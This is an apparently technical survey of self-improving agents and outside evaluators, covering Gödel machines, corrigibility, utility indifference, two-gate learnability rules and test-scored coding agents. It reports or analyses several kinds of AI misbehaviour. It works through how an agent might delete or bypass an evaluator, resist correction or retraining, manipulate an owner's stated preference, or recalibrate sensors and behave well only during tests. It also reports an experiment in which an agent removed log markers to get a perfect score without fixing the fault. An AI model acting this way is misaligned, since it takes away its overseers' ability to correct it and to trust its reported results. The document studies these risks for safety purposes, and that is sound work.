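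A participant in the same discussion noticed that the Gödel machine may treat a successor differently depending on how it is created. The machine needs a proof to install a program through its self-improvement module, but it might also use its ordinary actions to build a second machine that runs the program. It might then accept a program by one route and reject it by the other. The same utility function applies to both routes, so the asymmetry comes from the standard of evidence. This asymmetry is milder than the one that arises when the two routes have different objectives.

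### When two evaluators reduce to one

The strongest objection to the second premise is that the robot and its workshop are one larger agent, which has whatever objective explains their joint behaviour. Such an objective always exists trivially because, as noted earlier, any ordinary policy is optimal for a utility function that rewards following it. For the original robot and workshop, this function rewards delivering at step one and charging at step two.

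A function of this kind describes the pair's behaviour without explaining it. If Courier becomes the shortest program, the pair will charge first and deliver at step two, but the function still rewards the old behaviour. A useful objective for the larger agent would have to fit the choices the robot and the workshop would make in a range of situations.

Sometimes no such objective exists. Suppose the robot has charged at step one, and a hidden switch determines whether the robot or the workshop chooses the program for step two. The robot would choose Courier and the workshop would choose Idler. Whoever installs Courier, it delivers successfully with probability 0.9, and whoever installs Idler, it charges again. Let U be a utility function on world histories, which record only world actions and percepts. To fit the robot's choice, it must satisfy

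0.9 · U(charge, successful delivery) + 0.1 · U(charge, failed delivery) > U(charge, charge)

and to fit the workshop's choice, it must satisfy the same inequality with the sign reversed. No function can do both.

The argument works for any pair of options. If each option leads to the same probability distribution over histories at both choice points, and the two evaluators rank the options in opposite ways, then no single function of histories fits both rankings. Replacing expected utility with a risk-averse measure doesn't help, because any measure that depends only on the distribution must give an option the same value at both points.

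The evaluators can conflict even when they compare different pairs of options. Suppose there is a third program, Sweeper, and the robot prefers Sweeper to Courier and Courier to Idler, while the workshop prefers Idler to Sweeper. A single function would have to rank Sweeper above Courier, Courier above Idler and Idler above Sweeper, which is impossible.

A general test for whether choices fit expected utility is to take each choice and subtract each history's probability under the rejected option from its probability under the chosen one. If positive multiples of some of these differences add up to zero, no utility function fits the choices. With finitely many histories and finitely many strict choices, Gordan's theorem in linear algebra guarantees that a utility function exists in every other case. Two evaluators with different standards can therefore reduce to one if they never face choices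 that conflict in this way.

The test assumes that both evaluators make the same forecast. If the workshop prefers Idler only because it wrongly believes that Courier will crash, the two evaluators may share a utility function, and therefore a criterion, but differ in their forecasts.

A single utility function can always represent both evaluators if the history also records who chose. The function can then assign 1 to a successful delivery if the robot chose, and 1 to charging again if the workshop chose. But it assigns different utilities to histories that are identical in everything the robot did and saw in the world. This violates modification-independence, so the theorems that assume this condition no longer apply.

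The larger agent's objective also remains partly arbitrary. As written, the function gives an expected utility of 0.9 when the robot chooses and 1 when the workshop does, so the larger agent would prefer the workshop to choose. If charging again is worth only 0.5 after the workshop's choice, it would prefer the robot to choose. Both versions of the function predict the same choices of program, so we can't tell from those choices whether the larger agent would want the robot or the workshop in charge.

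Modification independence is not violated if the robot can see who is choosing. Suppose a red light comes on whenever the workshop is in control. The light is a percept, so it is part of the world history, and a modification-independent utility function may assign different utilities to histories with and without it.

Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, studies a case in which two levels of evaluation combine more naturally. The lower level pursues a goal, such as reaching a certain room, and receives a reward of 1 when it gets there. The higher level chooses the goal by its expected prediction error, which is

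V − V̂

where V is the true value of pursuing the goal and V̂ is the agent's current estimate of it. If the agent correctly values a familiar goal at 0.9, the difference is 0. An unfamiliar goal with a true value of 0.5 and an estimate of 0.1 has a difference of 0.4, so the agent chooses it. An agent that selected goals by value alone would keep choosing the nearest one it could reach.

When the goal is fixed and V̂ is constant, subtracting V̂ does not change which policy is best, so the best way to pursue the goal is the same by the higher level's standard as by the lower level's. Gershman points out that one can also write the whole process as an ordinary decision problem with a larger set of states that includes the facts about the agent that determine its goals. Hunger, for example, can count as a fact about the agent or as part of the environment's state.

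This enlargement preserves modification-independence if a fixed learning rule calculates V̂ from past actions and percepts, because V̂ is then a function of the world history. But if the agent can overwrite V̂ directly, two identical world histories can lead to different values, as they did with a record of who chose.

Gershman separates the levels mainly to reduce computation. With 100 locations and 100 possible goals, a single-level agent has to plan over 10,000 combinations, while an agent that has already fixed its goal has to plan over only the 100 locations. But the agent with a fixed goal may persist with a poor one for too long.

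### What one machine can simulate

Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, proves that a single machine can simulate a self-revising agent however many levels of revision it has, which may make the distinction between agents with and without a separate evaluator seem unnecessary. Let A be the outside source of answers, if any, that the agent may consult. The agent's state contains everything that can change, including its problem solver, its evaluator and the program that improves them. Lu's uniform simulation theorem states that if each step is computable with access to A, so is the agent's final output. If the agent always stops and correctly answers every instance of some yes-or-no problem, an ordinary program with access to A can also solve that problem.

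The proof treats all the agent's programs as data. The simulator stores the current state, calculates the next one, and repeats this until the agent stops. If the agent replaces its evaluator, or the improver that designs its evaluators, the simulator works on different data at the next step. The proof needs no preset limit on the number of revisions, so no amount of self-revision lets such an agent solve the halting problem for programs that consult A.

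The choice between programs has to be computable too. For any single yes-or-no question, either the trivial program that always answers "yes" or the one that always answers "no" is correct. An evaluator that installed the right one for every question would itself be solving the problem. If the evaluator relies on an outside source E, E has to be counted along with A. An agent with unchanged code can therefore gain new abilities from an evaluator with access to new information. If E is computable from A, the evaluator adds nothing to what the agent can compute in principle.

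Lu's theorem does not cover a process that settles on an answer without signaling that it has finished. For example, a program can answer "never stops" for a computation until that computation stops, then switch its answer to "stops". Its answer changes at most once and is eventually right for every computation, but no general method can determine when the current answer is final. Adding more levels of evaluation to an agent does not by itself create a process of this kind.

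Agents with equal reach can perform differently. An agent can store more answers every day and become much faster without becoming able to solve any new problem. Lu states that the theorem does not imply that all such agents perform equally well, and distinguishes proving that a rewrite increases utility from proving that the agent can compute something new.

For the same reason, equal computing power does not imply equal evaluation. If a program can compute an evaluation functional J, another program can compute −J with one extra operation, and the two disagree about every pair of options that J does not rank equally. One machine can run both, but something still has to determine which result it acts on. Even if the robot simulates its workshop perfectly, learns that Idler is coming, and therefore delivers at step one, it will still rank Courier above Idler.

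## What fails when the evaluator is outside the agent's objective

How much an agent loses because of an outside evaluator depends on how much control the evaluator has over the agent's choice. Suppose an agent can keep its present program, which scores 10 under its utility function, or install successor A, which scores 12, or successor B, which scores 9. An evaluator with a different standard scores the same options 0, −1 and +2, respectively.

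| What the evaluator does | Program that runs | Value to the agent | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks ties | A | 12 | 0 |
| Vetoes negative scores | Present program | 10 | 2 |
| Selects the program | B | 9 | 3 |

The loss is the value of the best option minus the value of the program that runs. It is also the most utility the agent would give up to bypass or replace the evaluator. For example, if the evaluator selects the program, the agent would give up 2.5 units of utility for a bypass, because it would end up with 9.5 instead of 9.

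Designers could instead multiply the evaluator's score by a weight *w* and add it to the agent's utility. The agent then ranks everything by a single functional, so uniform policy evaluation holds again, but under a different criterion. The three options are now worth 10, 12 − *w* and 9 + 2*w*. The agent picks A if *w* is below 1 and B if it is above 1, so the loss measured by the original utility function jumps from 0 to 3 as *w* passes 1.

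An evaluator that nearly agrees with the agent does little harm in a single choice. If its estimate of every option is within ε of the agent's, the option it selects is within 2ε of the best by the agent's estimate. Losses can still add up if the evaluator chooses at every step. If each choice loses at most L, assuming all later choices are optimal, the total discounted loss is at most L/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.9, that bound is 10L.

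### Where the proof for realistic agents breaks

Theorem 16 of Everitt and colleagues guarantees that every program a realistic agent comes to run chooses as well as the original would have. Neither they nor Schmidhuber consider an evaluator with its own standard, so the consequences for their theorems given here are inferred from the proofs and are not published results.

The proof of Theorem 16 rules out a worse successor because the agent could have done better by taking the same world action and installing its original policy. If an evaluator selects the successor, the agent doesn't have that option, so a worse successor is possible. Suppose the delivery robot has charged and the workshop has installed Idler. The original policy would now deliver, which is worth 0.9, while Idler's choice is worth 0, so the equality in the theorem fails at the first step after the workshop's decision.

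The proof can still hold under a veto because it needs only one particular alternative to be available. It holds if the evaluator never blocks the original policy and the set of programs it allows depends only on what has happened in the world. An agent that is already optimal then loses nothing. In the opening example, the agent loses 2 from the veto because its present program is not the best one available.

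The theorem still holds if the evaluator only breaks ties, since Everitt and colleagues allow the agent to break ties in any way. But exact ties may be rare, so designers might be tempted to let the evaluator decide whenever two successors are within some small ε of each other. This would make the agent the ε-optimiser that Tětek and colleagues studied, which can install successors that eventually earn nothing.

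The theorem can also fail when the agent makes every choice itself. Suppose that after the robot charges, an inspector reads its program and cuts the power if the program has more than 1,000 lines. Courier has 1,200 lines, and a cut-down version with 900 lines delivers successfully with probability 0.6. Two histories that differ only in the program they name can now lead to different percepts, which violates modification-independence.

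The robot still ranks everything by one standard, and its forecast is correct. Courier is worth nothing because it will lose power, and the cut-down version is worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. A robot that starts with Courier must therefore rewrite itself to earn anything, whereas under modification-independence an agent can always do as well without rewriting itself. Hibbard's proposition does not apply here either, because it assumes that the environment cannot read the agent's program.

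Self-AIXI's convergence to AIXI depends on different assumptions, that the agent learns to predict its own actions and that it takes the action that looks best. If an evaluator overrides some of its actions, Self-AIXI may still learn to predict the resulting actions, provided that the combined policy of agent and evaluator is among those it considers. But if the evaluator keeps replacing the action that looks best, the agent can miss an available gain indefinitely.

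### An evaluator in the Gödel machine's program or in its environment

The Gödel machine's Theorem 4.1 does not cover programs that an evaluator installs based on its own scores rather than a proof. In the opening example, the evaluator would install B, although no machine with true axioms could prove that 9 is more than 10.

Suppose instead that a rewrite needs both a proof and the evaluator's approval. Theorem 4.1 then holds for every rewrite the machine makes, but waiting may be worth less. In an earlier example, a machine that would earn 50 without any rewrite turned down a program worth 60 because its searcher was about to find one worth 80. If the evaluator is certain to block the program worth 80, waiting is worth only 50, and the machine may be able to prove that it should switch to the program worth 60. This rewrite is still globally optimal in Schmidhuber's sense, because the value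 of waiting accounts for how the evaluator will treat later candidates.

Whether the evaluator survives depends on where its code is. Schmidhuber allows a rewrite to overwrite the whole program, so a machine can delete an evaluator that is part of the program if it can get such a rewrite approved. Getting approval may be easy. The veto in the opening example blocks A, but the searcher could first propose a copy of the present program without the evaluator. If the evaluator judges programs by their immediate behaviour, this copy scores 0, the same as the original, and passes. The copy then installs A. If the detour loses 0.1, it is worth 11.9, compared with 10 for staying under the veto.

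To prevent this, the evaluator has to score each program by the successors it will later install. The evaluator therefore needs a realistic forecast as much as the agent does, and it has the same difficulty with successors that are too capable to predict.

The machine cannot directly delete an evaluator in the environment by rewriting itself. Suppose outsiders restore the present program from a backup whenever the machine installs A. If the machine's axioms describe this correctly, it can work out that installing A achieves nothing, and Theorem 4.1 still holds. The machine would then treat the outsiders like any other obstacle and might use its ordinary actions to stop them. If the axioms omit the outsiders, the machine may derive from them that A is worth 12 and make a useless rewrite.

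Vague axioms make the machine too cautious. If they specify only that the outsiders may deduct up to 5 after any rewrite, the machine can prove only that A is worth at least 7, which is not enough to justify replacing a program worth 10. If the axioms put the probability of a deduction of 5 at 10%, A has an expected value of 11.5 and the machine can justify switching to it.

Schmidhuber's claim that all meta-levels collapse into one also requires the evaluator and the machine to share a standard. When the machine proves that a rewrite will improve later rewrites, it defines improvement by its own utility function. The proof does not show that an evaluator with a different standard will consider those later rewrites improvements, or allow them.

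### Why agents resist correction

Designers who want to correct an agent are also outside evaluators if they judge its utility function by a standard the function does not contain. An agent is corrigible if it lets them make the correction. Everitt and colleagues, citing a 2015 paper on corrigibility by Soares and colleagues, warn that a realistic agent will resist its designers' attempts to replace a badly specified utility function.

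Suppose the delivery robot's utility function counts all deliveries, and its designers want one that counts only parcels that arrive intact. The present program makes 0.8 deliveries per step, 0.3 of them intact. Under the new function the robot would make 0.6 per step, 0.5 of them intact. With γ = 0.9, the totals are ten times these figures:

| Who is judging | Keep the old function | Accept the new one |
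|---|---|---|
| Designers | 3 | 5 |
| Realistic agent | 8 | 6 |
| Ignorant agent | 8 | 8 |
| Hedonistic agent | 8 | 3, or 5 with an accurate forecast |

The realistic agent would accept a loss of up to 2 to prevent the correction. The ignorant agent doesn't resist, because it expects to keep behaving as it does now. The hedonistic agent judges the change by the new function, which is harder to satisfy, so it resists too. It would welcome a correction that made its goal easier to satisfy.

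The same conflict arises if an agent learns what people want by replacing its utility function, because a realistic agent would rather stop learning. Suppose the robot values deliveries, and next week its designers will ask its owner whether she prefers deliveries or cleaning and install the matching function. The robot puts the chance of "cleaning" at 40%, and its current function values a full delivery service at 10. Waiting for the answer then has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 = 6 under that function, and disabling the update has a utility of 10, so the robot would give up as much as 4 units of utility to avoid learning.

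Designers can avoid this by giving the robot a fixed function that counts whichever service the owner prefers. If both services are worth 10, ignoring her answer and delivering is worth 6, while acting on her answer is worth 10, so the robot would give up as much as 4 in value to keep learning. The owner's preference is now part of the objective, so her answer is evidence about that preference and no longer a competing standard.

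This creates a new risk if the robot can influence the answer. Suppose the function uses the preference the owner states, and cleaning is worth only 8 when she prefers it. Asking honestly is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 8 = 9.2, but persuading her to say "deliveries" is worth 10. If the function instead uses her preference from before the robot spoke to her, persuading her and then delivering is worth only 6. The designers then have to find a way for the robot to infer that earlier preference.

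### Tampering with the score

An agent can also leave the evaluator in charge but interfere with its measurements. This is the same kind of interference as reward tampering, in which an agent changes the process that produces its reward instead of improving what the reward is meant to measure.

Suppose the evaluator in the opening example gives A a score of −1 because A wears down the wheels. If the agent recalibrates the wear sensor so that A scores +3, the evaluator will select A, and the agent gains 3 without defying the evaluator's decision. The agent could also write a version of A that drives gently only during tests. Theorem 16 does not rule out either strategy, because it applies only when the agent chooses its own successors.

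Designers might try to remove the conflict by making the evaluator's score the agent's entire objective. The agent then prefers B and has no reason to bypass the evaluator. But it has a reason, or a stronger one than before, to raise the reported score of whatever program it runs. If tampering could raise B's score from 2 to 10, the agent would give up as many as 8 points to do it.

Whether an agent acts on these incentives also depends on its chance of success. An attempt to bypass the selecting evaluator that succeeds 40% of the time gains 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 in utility on average. If making the attempt uses up 1 unit of utility, the agent will try it. If better security lowers the chance of success to 20%, the average gain falls to 0.6 and the agent will not try. It still has the same reason to look for a better method, and a more capable successor may find one.

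### Utility indifference and other repairs

One proposed repair, called utility indifference, compensates the agent for whatever it loses when someone intervenes. In the opening example, the agent expects 12 if it is free to choose and 9 if the evaluator installs B. A compensation of 3 makes both outcomes worth 12 to the agent, so it would not give up any utility to bypass the evaluator.

However, the agent also has no reason to keep the evaluator working. Suppose the evaluator needs a data connection, and maintaining it lowers the agent's utility by 0.1. The agent otherwise expects a utility of 12 with or without the connection, so it will let the connection fail to avoid the loss. Even if maintenance didn't lower utility, successors with and without the connection would have the same expected utility, and Theorem 16 allows the agent to install either.

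An indifferent agent also neglects to prepare for the intervention. Suppose the evaluator has a 50% chance of installing B, and the agent could give up 0.5 utility now to raise B's value from 9 to 11. Under the agent's ordinary utility function this is worthwhile, because the expected gain is 0.5 × 2 = 1. With utility indifference, however, the compensation would fall from 3 to 1, which would cancel the gain.

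The compensation also has to be accurate. If the designers set it at 4, the agent would accept a loss of up to 1 to provoke an intervention, and if they set it at 2, it would accept a loss of up to 1 to prevent one. The right amount depends on how well the agent would have done without the intervention, which may be hard to estimate for an agent that keeps improving.

A penalty for bypassing the evaluator is simpler, but it deters only the methods it covers. In the example, it has to be at least 3. If the penalty depends on which program the agent names, the utility function is no longer modification-independent, and Theorem 16 no longer applies. A penalty for a visible act, such as cutting a cable, avoids this problem but may not cover other ways of bypassing the evaluator.

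Because its forecast is false, the ignorant value function makes an agent indifferent to correction without any compensation, but also equally indifferent to damaging itself. A designer who used it would need another way to protect the agent from its own rewrites, such as an evaluator the agent cannot change. None of these repairs combines an accurate forecast with a reason to preserve the evaluator.

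### When the outside standard is better

All the losses so far are measured by the agent's own utility function, which Everitt and colleagues assume captures what the designers want. They acknowledge that a guarantee against harmful self-modification helps little if that function is bad.

Suppose the designers think there is a probability *q* that the agent's values of 10, 12 and 9 are right. Otherwise the present program is worth 10, A is worth 4 and B is worth 11. The expected values of the three arrangements are:

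- An evaluator that only breaks ties: 12*q* + 4(1 − *q*) = 4 + 8*q*
- An evaluator with a veto: 10
- An evaluator that selects: 9*q* + 11(1 − *q*) = 11 − 2*q*

The evaluator should therefore select the program if *q* is below 50%, have a veto if it is between 50% and 75%, and only break ties if it is above 75%. An agent that shared the designers' doubts could reach the same decisions by maximising expected utility. The outside evaluator helps because the agent's utility function omits those doubts.

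An outside evaluator can also help when the agent's function is right but it has little evidence. Suppose an agent tests 100 successors that are all worth 10, and the tests have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The best result will be about 12.5 on average, so the agent will expect a large improvement that does not exist. A second test of the winner, with independent errors, would average 10. An agent with accurate beliefs about its tests would make this correction itself, but a less careful one benefits from an evaluator with fresh data.

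Schmidhuber plays down the limits of proof by saying that humans can't do much either if no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists. But people regularly choose between programs by testing them repeatedly, without proving anything about them.

### The utility-learning tension

*On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies how limited evidence can affect an agent that modifies the way it learns. The agent learns to label examples drawn independently from a fixed distribution. It can change its learning algorithm, the family of functions it can represent, its architecture, its hardware, and the procedure that approves changes. It makes a change once it has proved that, given its finite evidence, the change immediately increases its utility.

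This resembles the Gödel machine's rule, but the Gödel machine's utility includes all the reward it expects over the rest of its life. If its axioms are true, it will reject a change that improves its score now but does more harm later. Wang and colleagues' agent may accept such a change. They use the term "utility-learning tension" for the mismatch between what increases utility now and what keeps learning possible.

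For example, an agent might use polynomials to separate positive from negative points on a line. A polynomial of degree *d* can change sign at most *d* times, so a higher degree allows more complicated patterns. With 20 points, a polynomial of degree 19 can match any labels, even wrong ones. If utility measures only the fit to these points, the agent can keep increasing its utility by raising the degree while its predictions for new points get worse.

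The relevant measure of complexity is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that a family of functions can label in every possible way. For polynomials of degree *d* on a line, it is *d* + 1. Wang and colleagues' Theorem 1 states that some number of examples is enough to learn reliably, whatever the distribution, if and only if the union of all the families the agent can reach under its own rule has a finite VC dimension.

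A classical argument explains why an infinite dimension rules out such a guarantee. Suppose an agent has seen 1,000 examples and its reachable functions can label some set of 2,000 points in every possible way. At least 1,000 of those points are new to it. If their true labels are random, then on average it will get half of them wrong, which makes its error over the whole set at least 25%. With an infinite dimension, the same argument works for any number of examples.

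The theorem uses the union because limiting each family separately is not enough. A family with only one function has a VC dimension of 0, but if the agent can switch to any of infinitely many such families, its choice may be as unrestricted as if it had started with one enormous family.

Wang and colleagues also prove that some agents will destroy their own ability to learn in this sense. They assume that the agent can always find a change that raises the VC dimension by at least one without worsening the fit, and that its utility includes a bonus for a higher dimension. The agent then accepts such changes forever. The result is limited because the bonus directly rewards the increase in dimension that causes the damage. Without the bonus, an agent with 20 fixed examples would have no reason to keep raising the dimension once it fitted them perfectly, although it might already predict badly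 by then.

An agent may still learn well without the guarantee. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that modern neural networks often generalise far better than worst-case theory predicts. *Position*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, draws a stronger conclusion from their work. It argues that utility-driven self-modification can erode learnability itself and produce "structural incorrigibility", and that safety research should prioritise whether an agent will remain teachable. A structurally incorrigible agent might not resist correction, but its designers' examples would no longer determine how it behaves in other situations. This could happen, but Theorem 1 establishes only that nobody can rule it out for every distribution.

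### The two-gate rule and who protects it

Wang and colleagues propose a rule that accepts a change only if it passes two tests. The first requires the error on a separate validation set to fall by at least

2ε + τ

where ε is the largest likely difference between measured and true error, and τ is the improvement the designers want. The factor of 2 is there because the errors of the old and new predictors may both be mismeasured. The second test requires the new family to lie within a fixed collection of functions whose VC dimension is at most K, a limit that can be higher when there is more training data.

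By Theorem 2, with high probability, every accepted change then reduces the true error by at least τ. Since the error can't fall below zero, an agent with τ = 0.02 can make at most 50 changes. The theorem also guarantees that, with enough training data, the final predictor will be close to the best in its own family, but there may still be a much better one in another family that the rule would have allowed.

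The rule can be very conservative. The value of ε is proportional to √((K + log(1/δ))/n), where *n* is the number of validation examples and δ is the accepted chance of failure. If the constant of proportionality is 1, K = 10 and δ = 0.05, then ε is about 0.1 with 1,300 examples, so for τ = 0.02 the measured error has to fall by 0.22. The rule would usually reject a change that reduces the true error from 0.30 to 0.20. With 130,000 examples the measured error has to fall by only 0.04, and the rule would accept the same change.

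An earlier version of the paper included experiments, which the current version omits, relying on the proofs. In one experiment, a learner that kept adding capacity reached a test loss of 0.409, while one with a capacity limit reached 0.350. Wang and colleagues described this as a 17% improvement, although the reduction from 0.409 is 14%. In another, the learner kept the same family of functions and changed only how it trained. Limiting the total size of its training steps kept the gap between training and test loss small, and the gap was larger when a learner continued past the limit.

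A limit on VC dimension does not rule out every harmful change. Wang and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to learn a threshold, the whole number at which the correct label switches from 0 to 1. The set of all such thresholds has a VC dimension of only 1, but an agent that moves to hardware with a fixed, finite memory can no longer learn every threshold. A machine with 1,000 possible memory states can distinguish at most 1,000 of them, however many examples it sees.

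The two-gate rule is a veto, in the sense of the opening example. It accepts or rejects changes based on validation error and complexity, regardless of the agent's utility function. An agent whose utility includes a bonus for complexity loses utility each time the rule blocks a change, and would give up to that much utility to remove the rule.

Wang and colleagues' guarantee therefore holds only if the agent cannot change the procedure that approves changes, or if every change to that procedure preserves the same limit on complexity. Under the first condition, the agent can never improve the procedure. Under the second, the procedure must reject a successor that performs well on the validation set but has dropped the limit, such as the copy of the Gödel machine's program that lacked only the evaluator.

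## Self-improving coding agents scored from outside

Several recent systems are named after the Gödel machine but accept rewrites based on test scores instead of proofs. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) traces one line of this work from Gödel Agent, which modifies itself while running, to the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine. In the last two systems, each agent writes software and consists of a language model and a surrounding program that contains its prompts, tools and working routine. The agent can rewrite the program, but the model stays the same. A separate search procedure, which the agent cannot edit, selects which versions to keep, test and build on.

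### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, start with one simple agent that can run commands and edit files. They store its descendants in an archive, which grows by repeating four steps:

1. The search picks a parent from the archive.
2. Another language model reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement. The parent then makes this change to its own code, which creates a child.
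3. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents attempt up to 200.
4. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

A child doesn't need to score higher than its parent to stay in the archive. Scores matter mainly when the search picks the next parent, with a probability proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) · 1/(1 + n)

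where α is the share of tasks the agent solved and *n* is its number of working children. An agent that solved 50% and has nine such children has a weight of 0.05, about the same as one that solved 20% and has none. Weak agents therefore keep some chance of producing descendants, and the ancestors of the best agent include two that scored below their own parents.

After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks it attempted from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from Python projects. Zhang and colleagues also used Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, and compared the full system with three restricted versions:

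| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Starting agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Search always builds on the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Search keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

On SWE-bench, the full run gained 30 points, while a run in which the starting agent wrote every change gained 19. The 11-point difference is the evidence that self-improvement helps, but the two runs didn't spend the same amount. The full run cost about $22,000 and the other about $10,000.

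The Polyglot scores come from only 50 tasks. On the whole benchmark, the improvement was smaller, from 14.2% to 30.7%, probably in part because the search had favoured agents that happened to do well on those 50. Some of the gains carried over to other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent developed on SWE-bench solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. Much less of the gain carried over on Polyglot, where the agent developed on that benchmark solved 36.8% of tasks with the same Claude model, compared with 35.6% for the starting agent.

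### A higher score without the work

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to correct a fault in which the language model wrote text that looked like the output of a tool it had never used. They scored agents by checking each agent's logs for certain markers. One agent reached the perfect score of 2 after only two modifications by removing the markers that the check relied on, without correcting the fault. Another agent made progress on the fault and scored 1.67.

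The agents had instructions to leave the markers alone and could not see the checking code. Zhang and colleagues report that agents cheated this way more often when they could see the code. Keeping an evaluator outside the program protects the evaluator's rule, but its measurements may still depend on records the program writes.

In the theoretical models, an agent tampers with a score because it expects to gain utility. The search generates many variants and favours those with high scores, so an edit that disables the check can spread even if no agent values the score.

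Zhang and colleagues ran all agents in isolated environments with time limits and recorded every change. They also suggest giving such a system a part that it cannot modify and that can evaluate and stop the rest.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin search treats a good coder as a good parent. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, found that an agent's own score is only a weak guide to how well its descendants will do. They borrow the term "clade" from biology for an agent together with all its descendants. The agent's clade metaproductivity, or CMP, is the expected score of the best agent in its clade when the search ends:

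CMP(a) = E[ max U(a′) over every a′ in the final clade of a ]

Here U is the share of benchmark tasks an agent solves, and E averages over the ways the search might continue. The formula assumes the search will select the best agent. If it might not, CMP uses the score of whichever agent the search would select.

CMP resembles the realistic value function because it uses one criterion throughout and bases its forecasts on the programs that will actually make the later rewrites. The Huxley search cannot measure CMP directly, so it estimates it from all the test results in the clade so far. Suppose one agent passes 4 of 10 tests and its two children pass 7 and 8. Its estimate is 19/30, or 63%. Another agent passes 6 of 10, but its two children pass 3 each, so its estimate is 40%. The search will usually build on the first agent, even though that agent passed fewer tests itself.

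The estimate is an average, while CMP depends on the best descendant. If one agent in a clade passes 9 of 10 tests and four others pass 1 of 10 each, the average is 26%. The search reduces this gap by testing promising agents more often. If the strong agent takes 90 more tests and passes 81, the estimate rises to 67%.

Wang and colleagues measured how well different estimates predicted the best score among an agent's descendants. To avoid giving their own estimate an unfair advantage, they excluded from it the agent's own results and the whole branch containing the best descendant. They compared this estimate with the agent's own score, which is used by the Darwin search and by SICA, an earlier system that always modifies its best agent so far. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. The weighted correlations give more weight to estimates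 based on more tests.

| Estimate | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score (SICA) | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Own score (Darwin) | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| Clade average (Huxley) | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

The clade average does better in every column, though not by much in the unweighted SWE-bench comparison.

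The evidence that this leads to better agents is weaker. All three searches began with an agent that solved 40% of a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks. After 800 tests each, the Huxley search had found an agent that solved 56.7% and the Darwin search one that solved 53.3%, a difference of two tasks that could easily be chance. The Huxley search's reduction in computation is more convincing, from 1,231 processor-hours to 517, although some of it comes from running tests and rewrites in parallel.

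In a larger run on all 500 tasks, the Huxley search raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues then tested the resulting agent on 207 tasks from a related benchmark that it had not seen during the search. It solved 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for its starting agent. With the same language model, SWE-agent, a leading system designed by people, solved 39.6%, or one task fewer than the Huxley agent.

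### How close this is to a Gödel machine

Wang and colleagues prove that a machine with access to the true CMP could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. They first simplify the Gödel machine so that at each step it keeps either a parent or its child, and the agent it keeps produces the next child. The machine can never return to an earlier ancestor, so every agent it could end up with belongs to the clade of the one it keeps. The CMP of each option therefore equals the value of choosing it.

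Suppose the parent solves 50% of tasks and the child solves 45%. If no rewrites are left, the machine should keep the parent. If ten rewrites are left, it should keep the child if the child's descendants would reach 70% and the parent's only 60%.

The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- Only the final agent's score matters, so nothing the machine does along the way earns reward.
- Tests are repeatable, and an agent's expected result on a task does not depend on when it takes the test or what happened before.
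- The machine knows the utility function completely.
- Proofs use none of the budget, and each rewrite uses exactly one unit of a known, finite budget.

These assumptions remove much of what made the original problem difficult, including the time spent on proofs and the reward missed during that time. The simplified machine also receives perfect forecasts of what its descendants will achieve, so it never has to establish that their reasoning is sound. The theorem shows that CMP is the right quantity to estimate in this setting, but it doesn't bound how much worse a search may do with the clade average than with the true CMP.

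### Evaluators that change with the agents

A benchmark can check a program by running it, but scientific papers have no comparable test. A language model can review them instead, though a search may learn to satisfy a fixed reviewer without producing better papers. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) ran a search with a fixed reviewer, and by the end the reviewer accepted all 75 papers in the validation set.

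In their own system, each version in the archive contains agents that do the tasks, evaluators that judge the results, and a meta-agent that can edit all of this code, including its own. The search runs in epochs, and one frozen evaluator judges every agent's work during each epoch. Meanwhile, the search tests possible replacement evaluators on an anchor, a fixed set of examples with independent labels, such as papers that human reviewers have accepted or rejected.

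At the end of the epoch, a new evaluator replaces the current one only if it does better on the anchor. The comparison uses a cautious estimate of accuracy, the 5th percentile of the values plausible given the results. An evaluator that is right on 9 of 10 examples gets about 0.64, while one that is right on 80 of 100 gets about 0.73, so the second would win despite its lower raw score. After a replacement, the search erases every score that depended on the old evaluator, because old and new scores reflect different standards.

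Iacob and colleagues compare this system with a Huxley-style search whose evaluator never changes:

| Task | Measure | Fixed evaluator | Evolving evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (long programming tasks) | Unseen tasks solved | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Polyglot | Unseen tasks solved | 69.9% | 71.7% |
| Scientific papers | Acceptance by four model reviewers | 21.8% | 40.5% |
| Olympiad proofs | Mean grade out of 7 | 3.73 | 4.33 |

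The programming gains are small, at two of 28 tasks on DeepSWE and three of 166 on Polyglot, and come from one search per method. There is also reason to doubt that the evolving reviewer's judgements produced the DeepSWE gain. The search replaced its code reviewer 11 times but created the winning coder after only three replacements. Every reviewer before the last accepted between 82% and 100% of the faulty programs it saw, so its verdicts were barely informative. The work on reviewers may have helped in another way, since most of the accepted code changes affected code that the coder and reviewer shared.

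The result for papers is stronger. One of the four reviewers came from the evolving search, but excluding that reviewer still leaves acceptance rates of about 26% and 44%. The best writer used five times as much search as the baseline, but another writer reached 38.8% with about as much search as the baseline. But all four reviewers are language models, so the figures don't show that human readers would prefer the papers.

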